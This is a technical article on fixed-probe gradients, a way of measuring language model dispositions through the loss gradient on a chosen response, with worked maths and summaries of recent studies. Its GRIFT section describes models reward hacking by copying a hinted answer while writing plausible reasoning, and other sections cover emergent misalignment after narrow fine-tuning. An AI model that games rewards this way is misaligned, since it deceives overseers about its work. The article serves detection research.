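# Fixed-probe gradients as a measure of language model dispositions

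## What a fixed-probe gradient is

To compute a fixed-probe gradient, an investigator chooses a prompt and a response, computes how improbable the response is under a language model, and then computes how this number would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The gradient has one entry per weight, so billions of entries for a model of ordinary size. The prompt and response together are called the fixed probe because they stay identical across all the models or conditions being compared. Any difference between two gradients must therefore come from the weights or from other text that the investigator has placed before the probe.

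Gradients are normally used for training. An optimiser computes a gradient, moves the weights a small step against it and repeats, which is also why some researchers use gradients to predict how training data will affect a model. A fixed-probe measurement leaves the weights unchanged and uses the gradient itself as data. After it is compressed and scaled to a standard length, the gradient can serve as a gradient fingerprint, a vector that characterises a model or the condition it is in. "Fingerprint" has a separate meaning in work on model provenance, where *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *TokenPrint* (2026) identify a model or its lineage without computing gradients.

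### Scoring a response that the model did not write

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. To score an existing response, the program uses a procedure called teacher forcing. It feeds in the response's own tokens one by one and records the probability the model assigned to each, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

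The loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

With natural logarithms, a token of probability 0.7 contributes 0.36 to the loss and a token of probability 0.1 contributes 2.30. Ordinary language model training uses the same terms. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) writes the training loss as their average over all positions in a text. A fixed-probe gradient therefore needs only the ordinary training loss and a text that the investigator chooses.

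The parameter gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of L with respect to the weights. It is one of several things an investigator could measure in a model on the same probe. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares three of them: the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to make a prediction; the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations; and the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The texts were fixed, and each natural example came with its actual next word and an alternative that the researchers supplied, such as "he" in place of "she".

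In their setup, the activations just before the pronoun are the same whichever pronoun the investigator chooses as the target, because the model has not processed it yet. The gradients for "he" and "she" still differ, because the loss depends on the target. An investigator can therefore test many responses against the same internal state and get a different gradient for each. However, across 15 tasks and ten open-weight models, Drechsel and Herbold found that activations were best at detecting a concept, while gradients were best at supplying a direction in which to push the model to change its behaviour.

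### States and dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not it is currently showing. Sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code still has that disposition while it answers a question about the weather. The tendency lies in the model's weights and persists across conversations.

A prompt can produce the same behaviour without changing the model's weights. If a user instructs a model to refuse every request, the model refuses for the rest of that conversation. The instruction changes the model's state, meaning the activations it computes while the instruction is in its context.

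The gradient depends on both the model's weights and the text in front of the probe. If a model gives a refusal a probability of 10% on some probe, a stern system prompt or a round of fine-tuning might raise it to 70%, and either would change the gradient of the refusal. An investigator cannot tell from a single gradient which of the two happened. To separate them, the investigator has to hold the weights fixed and vary the text in front of the probe, or hold all the text fixed and vary the weights. The separation is still imperfect, because the tendency to obey a stern system prompt is itself a disposition that training put into the weights.

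Claims about dispositions also need to be tested on new data. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports a failed attempt to give behavioural dispositions to models of 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters. One approach changed the weights through LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices added to a weight matrix. Another adjusted attention while the model was running, and a third left the model unchanged and attached a small module to its last hidden state. The module seemed to work at first, but its score for telling good answers from bad, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.683 on data like those it was built on to 0.516 on new data. The study did not use gradients to measure dispositions, but a gradient-based measure could fail in the same way.

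### The gradient at the output head

The last step of a language model is simple enough to work out by hand. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) writes the model as a backbone, which turns the text so far into a vector, followed by one linear layer. Call the vector the hidden state h. The linear layer is the output head, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token k is the dot product of row k with h:

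zₖ = wₖ · h

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the target is token y, the loss at this position is

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zₖ is exactly pₖ. The first term contributes −1 when k is the target and nothing otherwise. Write e for the one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Then

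∂L/∂z = p − e

Since zₖ depends on row k of W only through the product wₖ · h, the chain rule multiplies each entry by h, and the gradient for the whole matrix is

∂L/∂W = (p − e) hᵀ

This is a table with one row per token and one column per entry of the hidden state. The vector p − e is the output error, the difference between the model's probabilities and those of a model certain of the target. Because the table is the outer product of p − e and h, its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the product of their norms.

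Take a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a hidden state h = (1, 2), whose length is √5 ≈ 2.24. If the target is token 3, the error is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) and the three rows of the gradient are (0.7, 1.4), (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.9, −1.8). The error has length 1.16, so the gradient has norm 2.59. All three possible targets give:

| Target | Probability | Loss | Error p − e | Gradient norm |
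|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.7 | 0.36 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.84 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | 2.39 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 2.59 |

A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, so the signs for target 3 mean that a step would lower the scores of tokens 1 and 2 and raise the score of token 3. With a step size of 0.1 and h held constant, the probability of token 3 would rise from 0.10 to about 0.19. Computing the gradient does not require taking the step.

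### Why the gradient fades as a response becomes likely

The gradient for token 1, the likely one, is less than a third as long as the gradient for token 3. In general, the gradient shrinks toward zero as p(y) approaches 1. The target's entry in the error is p(y) − 1 and the other entries add up to 1 − p(y), so the length of the error is always between 1 − p(y) and √2 times that amount. If the probabilities in the example changed to (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the norm for token 1 would drop from 0.84 to 0.084.

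In that case the new error, (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01), points in the same direction as the old one. Rescaling all gradients to length one would therefore hide the difference between a model that gives the response 70% probability and one that gives it 97%. Rescaling also enlarges any rounding error in a near-zero gradient.

The gradient norm levels off as p(y) falls towards zero. The loss grows without limit, but the error vector can't be longer than √2, which caps the norm in the example at 3.16. Between token 2 and token 3, the loss rises by 43% and the norm by only 8%. The norm is therefore a poor substitute for the loss among unlikely responses, but the gradient also has a direction, which the loss lacks.

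Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) ran into this fading in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, a study of how language models choose among the German definite articles (*der*, *die*, *das* and their case forms). They took sentences from German Wikipedia, masked the article and computed parameter gradients for fixed targets. The models often gave the correct article such a high probability that its gradient was close to zero, and a small network that the researchers trained on those gradients became unstable. The researchers switched the network's input to gradients for a wrong article, which usually had a much lower probability. Similarly, a probe yields very little gradient to compare if all the models already give its response with near certainty.

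### Deeper layers

The gradient has the same form for the output head and for the hundreds of matrices below it. For any weights, the gradient of the loss at a position is Jᵀ(p − e), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to those weights. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) gives this formula with slightly different symbols. The output error, p − e, is the same for every layer, and only J changes.

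*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the individual matrices of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Suppose a layer multiplies an incoming activation x by a weight matrix. The algorithm that computes gradients works backward from the loss and produces an error vector δ for that layer's output. The gradient of the matrix is the product of x and δ, just as the gradient at the head was the product of the hidden state and the output error. The algorithm then multiplies δ by the transpose of the weight matrix to get the error for the layer below, and repeats the step there.

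The first error passed down this way is a weighted sum of the rows of the output head. For target 3 in the example, it equals 0.7w₁ + 0.2w₂ − 0.9w₃. The target's row has a large negative weight, and every other row has a positive weight equal to its probability. The sum has as many entries as the hidden state, usually some thousands, while the output error has one entry per token, perhaps a hundred thousand. Two different output errors can therefore send nearly the same error to the layers below, which is why *Lost in Backpropagation* calls the head a gradient bottleneck in its subtitle.

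A text of n tokens passes n activations through each matrix, and the matrix's gradient is the sum of n outer products, each formed from a pair of vectors. Katz and colleagues proved that the gradient's rank is therefore at most n. They checked this on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B with 100 prompts, each paired with a target answer from a dataset, so the text was fixed and the gradient was taken with respect to the parameters. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the length of the prompt in more than 98.5% of cases, but most positions contributed almost nothing. In GPT-2 XL, the larger contributions came from the sentence subject's tokens in the early layers and from the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers.

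The analysis leaves out layer normalisation and dropout and does not examine the attention layers, through which positions exchange information. Omitting attention matters because, according to *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, each position receives error from its own prediction and from all later predictions that drew on it. The gradient of a ten-token response is therefore more than the sum of ten separate readings. Part of it reflects how the model processed the prompt and early tokens for use in later predictions.

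### The average over the model's own samples is zero

An investigator with no particular response in mind might let the model write one and take the gradient on that, which gives an own-output gradient. Averaged over many samples from the model, this gradient comes to zero. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up course, proves this in three lines and calls it the expected grad-log-prob lemma.

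1. Probabilities add up to one: Σ p(y) = 1.
2. The right-hand side is a constant, so the gradient of the left-hand side with respect to the weights is zero: Σ ∇p(y) = 0.
3. Since ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), it follows that Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = 0.

The last sum is the average of ∇log p(y) over the model's own samples, and the average gradient of the loss is its negative. The proof doesn't depend on the architecture, so the result holds for each layer separately. In the three-token example, the first entry of the average error is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0, and the other two entries are 0 by the same calculation.

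*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), which uses the lemma token by token, notes that the gradients cancel only in expectation. In the example, every sample has a gradient norm of at least 0.84, and the average norm is 1.32. The mean gradient is zero, so a single own-output gradient is just one random draw's deviation from that mean.

The result requires samples from the model's full distribution at temperature 1, a condition that everyday use of language models often violates. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token. In the example that would be token 1, giving a mean error of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) instead of zero. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, also keeps the errors from cancelling. If it removed token 3 and rescaled the others, the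 mean error would be about (−0.08, −0.02, 0.10).

Many programs divide each response's loss by its length. When lengths vary, the mean is then generally no longer zero, because the weight on each sample depends on what was sampled. Discarding samples based on their content has a similar effect.

The software that draws the samples must also compute the same probabilities as the software that takes the gradients. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examine systems where these probabilities differ because the two programs round numbers differently or hold different versions of the weights. They used own-output gradients over parameters. On a model of 0.6 billion parameters, with a sampler that stored its weights in eight bits, uncorrected training ended up 12.7 times as far from the reference as two independent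 reference runs were from each other. Subtracting the sampler's mean gradient at each token reduced this ratio to 0.8. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with top-p sampling. The paper records which tokens the sampler kept, takes gradients under that truncated distribution, and predicts a mean close to zero. The prediction failed, and the final method also subtracts the exact mean.

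### What fixed text measures instead

For fixed text the average has a different meaning. Let q be the probe distribution, that is, the share the investigator gives to each response in the probe set. The standard measure of how far the model's distribution p is from q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log q(y) − Σ q(y) log p(y)

The first sum does not involve the model's weights, so its gradient is zero. The second is the average loss over the probe set. The average gradient on fixed text therefore equals the gradient of KL(q‖p). Li and colleagues use the same identity, with the sign reversed, to describe their mismatched samplers. With a single response, q puts all its weight on that response and the divergence is the loss. When q equals p, the average gradient is zero, which is the lemma of the previous section.

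At the output head, the average error is p − q, the model's token probabilities minus the target weights. If an investigator uses tokens 2 and 3 as equally weighted targets, q is (0, 0.5, 0.5), the error is (0.7, −0.3, −0.4) and the gradient norm is 1.92. A fixed-probe gradient therefore compares the model with a reference the investigator chose, and it is only as meaningful as that reference.

Averaging over several responses can hide gradients that cancel. A probe set with tokens 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 7:2:1 would yield an average gradient of exactly zero, although no single response in the set has a zero gradient. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* describes the same ambiguity in models that learn to track a changing state, where a small average gradient can come from accurate predictions or from targets whose gradients cancel. Keeping the gradient of each response as well as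 the average is an easy way to tell these cases apart.

### Earlier uses of the idea

The use of gradients as descriptions goes back at least to Jaakkola and Haussler (1998), in *Exploiting Generative Models in Discriminative Classifiers*. They wanted to classify DNA and protein sequences of varying length with methods that require a fixed-length vector for every example. They took a probability model of the sequences and represented each sequence by the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Statisticians call this vector the Fisher score. The Fisher kernel measures the similarity of two sequences as the inner product of their scores, weighted by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how the scores of the model's own samples vary around their mean of zero. This weighting makes the similarity independent of how the model is parametrised.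 Jaakkola and Haussler also offered a simpler version without the matrix, which they used where the model had several thousand parameters.

One of their experiments used a deliberately poor model that gave each of the four DNA letters a probability of 1/4 at every position, so its likelihoods could not distinguish one sequence from another. A classifier built on its gradients still recognised splice sites, the boundaries between the coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, more reliably than better probability models did on their own. Gradients can evidently carry information even when the likelihood carries none. However, their design compared many texts under one model, whereas a fixed-probe comparison uses the same text across different models or conditions.

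*Deep Fishing* (2015) applied the Fisher kernel to neural networks that classify images. The closest precursor to a fixed response was GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li proposed in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) for recognising images unlike anything in a classifier's training data. For every image, they took the parameter gradient against the same target, the uniform distribution over all classes, and used its size as the score. Familiar images tended to give larger gradients because the classifier's predictions for them were further from uniform. On an ImageNet classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, GradNorm wrongly accepted an average of 54.7% of unfamiliar ones across four test sets, while the best earlier method tested accepted 71.0%.

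Two checks by Huang and colleagues bear directly on language models. When they replaced the uniform target with the class the network had predicted, the pattern reversed, and familiar images gave the smaller gradients. This is the fading effect again, since training had already made those predictions confident. They also showed that their last-layer score, a sum of absolute values, is the product of the size of the features and the size of the output error. The gradient norm at a language model's output head factors in the same way, so a larger gradient may mean only that the hidden state had a larger norm.

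The interpretation of GradNorm is disputed. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) objects that nobody has explained why unfamiliar data should produce smaller gradients. It finds larger gradients in its own setting, which uses a different loss and a different rule for generating targets. This suggests that gradient size can't be interpreted without knowing the target.

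"Fixed-probe gradient" is a descriptive name that does not appear to be the established term for any method, and relevant studies use many other terms. There also appears to be no standard benchmark for comparing such measurements. The closest candidate that Drechsel and Herbold identify is AxBench, which tests how well internal features detect and steer concepts. They found that it does not transfer directly to gradient methods, because it pools activations over a whole input while their gradients are specific to one target position. They built their own set of 15 tasks instead.

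## Why score fixed text instead of the model's own output

An investigator can compare two models by taking each model's gradient on its own answer to a prompt, or by taking both gradients on the same fixed answer. Using each model's own answer makes the models hard to compare, because the text changes along with the model.

### Separating the text from the model

In the three-token example, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, suppose an investigator samples twice and gets token 1 and then token 3. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite directions. The two gradients at the output head have a cosine similarity of −0.60, so they point in largely opposite directions even though the model is the same. Two samples from this model will differ 46% of the time.

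Now suppose the investigator scores token 3 both times, but training has changed the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the hidden state is unchanged, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.99. Scoring a different token can therefore change the gradient's direction much more than a real change in the model does.

Averaging over many of a model's own outputs removes the noise from wording, but it leaves nothing to compare, because the average own-output gradient at temperature 1 is zero for every model. With fixed text, every model is scored on the same words, so wording can't cause a difference between them.

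### The cost of sampling

Most studies of model behaviour sample responses and count how many show the behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a typical example, used a language model to write ten test inputs for each behaviour, sampled ten responses to each input, and had a judge model decide whether each response showed the behaviour.

A hundred responses are enough for common behaviours but not for rare ones. If a behaviour has probability r per reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 replies, a hundred replies give a chance of less than 10%. To raise the chance to 95%, the investigator needs

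n = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 3,000

replies. Seeing the behaviour once still says little about how common it is. Estimating the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 replies, and the investigator would have to repeat this for every model in the comparison.

Some researchers make rare behaviour more frequent by choosing test conditions that favour it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied 12 features of its test scenarios and put a goal conflict in 75% of them, partly because unsanctioned behaviour was otherwise too rare. The paper warns that this can bias the results, because the researchers got more feedback on the common configurations while designing the scenarios and may have underestimated unsanctioned behaviour in the rarer ones.

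Scoring a fixed response avoids these problems, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used tests on at most 1,000 queries to predict the worst response to tens of thousands. For most experiments they computed the probability of a specific harmful output, which takes one pass through the model and gives a usable number even when the output is very unlikely. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They caution that the probability of one output may not match the chance of a harmful answer, and that repeated sampling comes closer to measuring that chance. They scored fixed text but did not compute gradients.

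Fixed text also needs no judge model, which would add errors. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the loss on a fixed response, exact apart from rounding. The rate of a behaviour has a gradient too, but estimating the rate's gradient from samples means averaging ∇log p(y) over all replies, with every reply that lacks the behaviour counted as zero. If the behaviour occurs in one reply in 1,000, almost all the samples contribute nothing.

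### When generating the output is harmful or illegal

Sometimes an investigator can't sample from a model at all. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) considers websites that host LoRA adapters for image models. Some users train adapters to produce child sexual abuse material, and in the United States and elsewhere even attempting to generate such images is illegal, so a website cannot test an adapter by looking at its output.

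Gaussian probing feeds the adapted model random noise, the normal starting point for image generation in these models. It records the activations in a few chosen layers at each step and averages them over steps and noise samples, without producing an image. A simple classifier, trained on adapters of known type, then uses these averages to identify the type of new adapters.

The researchers tested the classifier on three image models, using 18, 34 and 74 adapters specialised for abuse material. Authorised organisations held these adapters throughout. The classifier recognised all of them, and its highest false alarm rate for adapters trained on ordinary images was 4.2%. The samples were small, and for the third model the researchers could use only four noise inputs per adapter. They present the result as evidence that the two groups can be told apart and do not claim near-perfect detection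 in practice.

A second test, on adapters for legal adult content, compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used the adapters' weights directly. Both had an AUROC of about 0.92, meaning they had about a 92% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The researchers then rescaled every layer's weight changes to the same size, which someone trying to evade detection could easily do. The weight-based classifier fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing scored 0.94. This supports measuring how a model responds to a standard input instead of inspecting its weights. However, the weight-based classifier did better on two of the three image models in an earlier test with unfamiliar training datasets.

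Gaussian probing has the same motivation as fixed-probe gradients, but it uses activations and has no response, loss or gradient. To score a fixed harmful response, an investigator must first obtain and store it, which may be illegal. Gaussian probing avoids this problem. Suriyakumar and colleagues rejected an earlier method for this reason, since it needed sample images of the forbidden kind. With a language model, the investigator could score a refusal instead.

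### One string is not a behaviour

A model can refuse often even if each particular refusal is unlikely. A 40-token refusal in which each token has probability 0.8 has a total probability of 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.00013, but five thousand differently worded refusals, each with this probability, would together make up two thirds of the model's replies. A small change in the model's style could lower one refusal's average probability per token from 0.8 to 0.75, which would make that refusal 13 times less likely without changing how often the model refuses.

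*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows that the probability of a wording can have little effect on whether the model's answer is correct. On school mathematics problems, an instruction-tuned model with 31 billion parameters began with its most likely first token 99.5% of the time. The 20th most likely token had a probability of about one in three million. When the researchers forced the model to begin its answers with less likely tokens, it solved the problems nearly as often. But in the base version, which had no instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the 20th.

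The base model's result points to a second problem with forced text, which can put a model in a situation it would hardly ever reach by itself. Suppose a model gives the first token of a 40-token refusal a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.95. The total loss is 8.9, the same as if it gave all 40 tokens a probability of 0.8. The model almost never starts this refusal, but 39 of the 40 terms in the loss measure how it would continue after someone else had started it.

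Very short responses have their own problems. Many multiple-choice tests compare only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. A model may give most of the probability to an opening such as "I believe the answer is", which leaves little for the four letters. It may also give "A" a high probability as the indefinite article at the start of a sentence, rather than as the answer.

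### Comparing forced probabilities with generated answers

Several recent studies have measured the same behaviour in both ways, which helps show how much these problems matter in practice. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models use the wrong pronouns for people. They converted three datasets so that each could test which pronoun a model gave the highest probability in a fixed sentence and which it used when writing freely. Across six models, the two methods gave conflicting results for 20.2% of the test items.

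Much of the agreement on the other 80% could be due to chance, because both tests usually find the correct pronoun. On one dataset the researchers also calculated a correlation for each model and pronoun, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest of the 23 values was 0.18, and most were indistinguishable from zero. One explanation they offer is that the models would be unlikely to write the fixed sentences themselves.

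*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tests models on focus, the part of a sentence that carries the emphasis. Asking the larger Gemma 4 models to choose between two sentences worked much better than comparing the sentences' probabilities. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that these models rarely mark emphasis unprompted, which lowers the probability of all sentences that mark it. It also argues that neither method has to be the true one, since they may measure different abilities, roughly like speaking and understanding.

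The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. In *daVinci-LLM* (2026), OLMo-2-7B scored slightly higher than Qwen-2.5-3B when the test compared the probabilities of given answers, but lower when the models had to write their own answers.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) is the most relevant comparison for dispositions that come from training. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They measured this effect using fixed pairs of one harmful and one harmless response. For each pair, they computed the margin, which is the log-probability of the harmful response minus that of the harmless one, here averaged per token. They did not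 compute parameter gradients.

On ten validation pairs, fine-tuning raised the margin by almost the same amount in all three models: 0.290 for medicine, 0.296 for finance and 0.290 for sports. When the models wrote freely, a judge found 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers misaligned. The margins reflected the change in all three models but barely distinguished the finance model, which had the highest rate of misaligned answers. The comparison is loose, because the free answers came from 168 other prompts and the medical model had written all the fixed responses. On nine prompts scored with both measures, the finance model had the highest margin and the highest rate of misaligned answers, but the other two models ranked in opposite order on the two measures. Haseeb and Tahir say that the margin does not directly estimate how often a model will produce misaligned text.

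Forced probabilities can also be more informative than generated answers. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) studies models that predict whether a shopper will respond to an offer such as a coupon. Using the same model and the same facts in the prompt, it compares the probability of "YES" read immediately with the probability read after the model has written a few sentences of reasoning. The immediate probability ranked the shoppers more accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to 0.145 AUROC. In one test, the model gave the same prediction for all 380 shoppers after reasoning, while its immediate probabilities had an AUROC of 0.766.

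The immediate probabilities were sometimes badly wrong in absolute terms. One model gave "YES" an average probability of 76%, although only 20% of the shoppers used the coupon. After written reasoning, its average was 21%. This study also checked predictions against what shoppers did, so it tested how well the researchers could extract knowledge from a model. A disposition concerns what the model itself will write, so forced probabilities have to be checked against its generated answers. Based on these studies, fixed text is a reasonable way to look for differences between models but a poor way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

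### GRIFT, the best case for own-output gradients

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham et al., 2026) introduced GRIFT, a method for detecting reward hacking from gradients on text the model wrote. A model reward hacks when it earns a high reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the task. In the paper's mathematics task, for example, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, so a model could copy the answer and still write reasoning that looked plausible.

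GRIFT computes the loss on the model's written reasoning, given the prompt, and turns its gradient into a fingerprint:

1. It compares the hidden states of neighbouring layers and picks the five layers where they change most.
2. It inserts LoRA adapters into these layers and takes the gradient with respect to the adapters only.
3. It shortens this gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, meaning multiplication by a fixed random matrix, and scales the result to length one.

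On a logic task, selecting layers raised the F1 score for detection at an early checkpoint from 73 to 83 out of 100 and cut the reported time per sample from 10.2 to 2.8 minutes. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the method catches.

The K-means algorithm then sorts the fingerprints from one checkpoint into two groups by assigning each fingerprint to the nearer of two centres. A strong language model reads the 16 responses closest to each centre, and the group with more honest solutions is labelled non-hacking. Each response then gets a score based on its distances from the two centres. In the formula, a higher score means that hacking is more likely, although the paper's introduction describes the score the other way round.

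Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two earlier methods. CoT-Monitor has a language model judge the reasoning. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at various points and checks how early the model can give the rewarded answer. On the logic task, GRIFT's F1 was about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 40% for CoT-Monitor. On a programming task, the figures were about 80%, 60% and 10%, in the same order. Early in training on the mathematics task, GRIFT scored 67% to 77%, while the two earlier methods reached at most 53% and 43%.

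Some of GRIFT's advantage over CoT-Monitor may come from the choice of judge. GRIFT used GPT-5.3 to label its groups, while CoT-Monitor used older Qwen models with 32 or 72 billion parameters. GPT-5.3 was too lenient. On the programming task, it rated 94% to 100% of the non-hacking group as honest, while a test that replaced the hint with a wrong one put the figure at 55% to 59%. GPT-5.3 still picked the right group each time.

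A more informative comparison applied the same grouping procedure to other descriptions of the mathematics responses. These are the F1 scores at four points in training:

| Training step | GRIFT | Hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning, did worse than the gradients, as did the hidden states from the same five layers. There was also no clear difference between hacking and honest responses in length or gradient norm. The gradients therefore seem to capture information that simpler descriptions of the text miss.

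All three methods in the table collapsed at step 20, when 92% of the responses were hacking. Wang and colleagues explain that K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the large hacking group instead of isolating the few honest responses. At that step, fewer than half of the responses in the supposedly honest group passed the test with the wrong hint. With hacking as the positive class, flagging every response would have given an F1 of 0.96. The researchers argue that detection matters most earlier in training, when someone can still intervene. However, an investigator given a finished model may not know which stage it has reached.

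They also used GRIFT to select training data. They took a model from before hacking became dominant and trained it further on responses that GRIFT had classed as honest. In the mathematics task, the model then solved 37.1% of problems without relying on the hint, compared with 35.0% when TRACE selected the data and 32.0% with random selection. The gain was larger in programming, where the figures were 23.3% with GRIFT, 15.4% with TRACE and 15.9% with random selection.

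### Judging a single piece of reasoning

GRIFT has to use the model's own text because it evaluates individual responses. Suppose a model solves one problem honestly and copies the answer for another. Its weights are the same in both cases, so a fixed prompt and response would give the same gradient and could not show which answer was copied. An investigator could place each solution in front of the fixed probe, but the gradient would then measure how reading the solution affects the model's next response, not how the model arrived at the solution.

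The usual objection to own-output gradients is also weaker here. Within one checkpoint the weights are constant, so fingerprints differ only because of the prompts and responses, and the responses are what the investigator wants to tell apart. GRIFT forms new groups at every checkpoint and never has to compare fingerprints from different versions of the model. A fixed probe would be better for that comparison, because both the text and the weights would have changed.

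## Choosing the prompts and the fixed responses

To measure a model's tendency to refuse, a researcher could score the single word "Unfortunately", a stock sentence such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that", or a paragraph explaining why one particular request is harmful. All three express refusal, but they give different gradients on the same model. Part of the difference comes from their length, their opening words and how much similar text the model was trained on.

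### A single word

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) used one-word responses to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly or decline to answer. They placed a fixed response, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", after the question and took the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's parameters. GradSafe, a method for detecting unsafe prompts, also uses "Sure".

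A one-word response such as "Sure" tests the model at the start of its reply, and there is almost no length to control for. But the word is ambiguous, since it can open a helpful answer or a reply such as "Sure, but that's not quite true". A model with a casual style may also give "Sure" a higher probability than a formal model that is just as likely to help.

Kamat and colleagues chose "Sure" to reflect a tendency to answer and "Unfortunately" to reflect a tendency to abstain. They averaged the gradients of questions with known outcomes to make reference gradients, then compared each new question's gradient with these references by cosine similarity. Three outcomes, two words for the references and two words for the new questions gave 12 combinations. Classifiers trained on the different combinations varied in accuracy by less than two percentage points. Kamat and colleagues conclude that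 the signal comes from how the model processes the question and not from the choice of word. This is convenient for predicting errors, but it weakens the idea that the gradient of "Sure" measures willingness to answer, since "Unfortunately" works about as well.

The overlap may come partly from the output error. For two target tokens a and b, the errors are p − e(a) and p − e(b), which share the term p. If the model gives 90% probability to some third token and spreads the rest over many tokens, the cosine similarity between the two errors is about 0.45. The hidden state before the first response token is the same for both targets, so the gradients at the output head have the same cosine similarity as the errors, whatever the two tokens mean.

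### Stock refusals, explanations and tailored replies

A stock refusal fits almost any harmful request, so an investigator can reuse it across prompts. An explanatory refusal adds reasons but can also be reused. A reply written for each prompt is closer to what a helpful model would write, and it still counts as a fixed probe if the investigator scores every model on the same prompt and reply.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared these responses on Llama-3-8B in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. For four harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, they computed the gradient of each kind of response with respect to the output head only. They did not update the model between measurements, so only the response text changed. The last column gives each gradient's cosine similarity to the gradient of the fixed refusal.

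| Response | Norm of gradient | Loss | Similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 58.56 | 6.74 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary string, same for every prompt | 54.37 | 7.09 | 0.30 |
| Explanatory refusal, same for every prompt | 26.22 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| Natural reply for each prompt | 7.34 | 1.23 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal gave a gradient eight times as large as the natural replies did. The arbitrary string, which was unrelated to the requests, gave a gradient almost as large as the refusal did. The model assigned both texts a very low probability. If the losses are averages per token, as is usual, a typical token had a probability of about 0.1% in both, compared with 29% in the natural replies. A large norm can therefore mean that the text is unfamiliar, so the refusal's large gradient does not by itself show that the model has a strong tendency against refusing.

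The gradient directions did not follow the meaning of the responses either. The fixed refusal's gradient was slightly more similar to the arbitrary string's than to the explanatory refusal's, even though the two refusals express the same decision.
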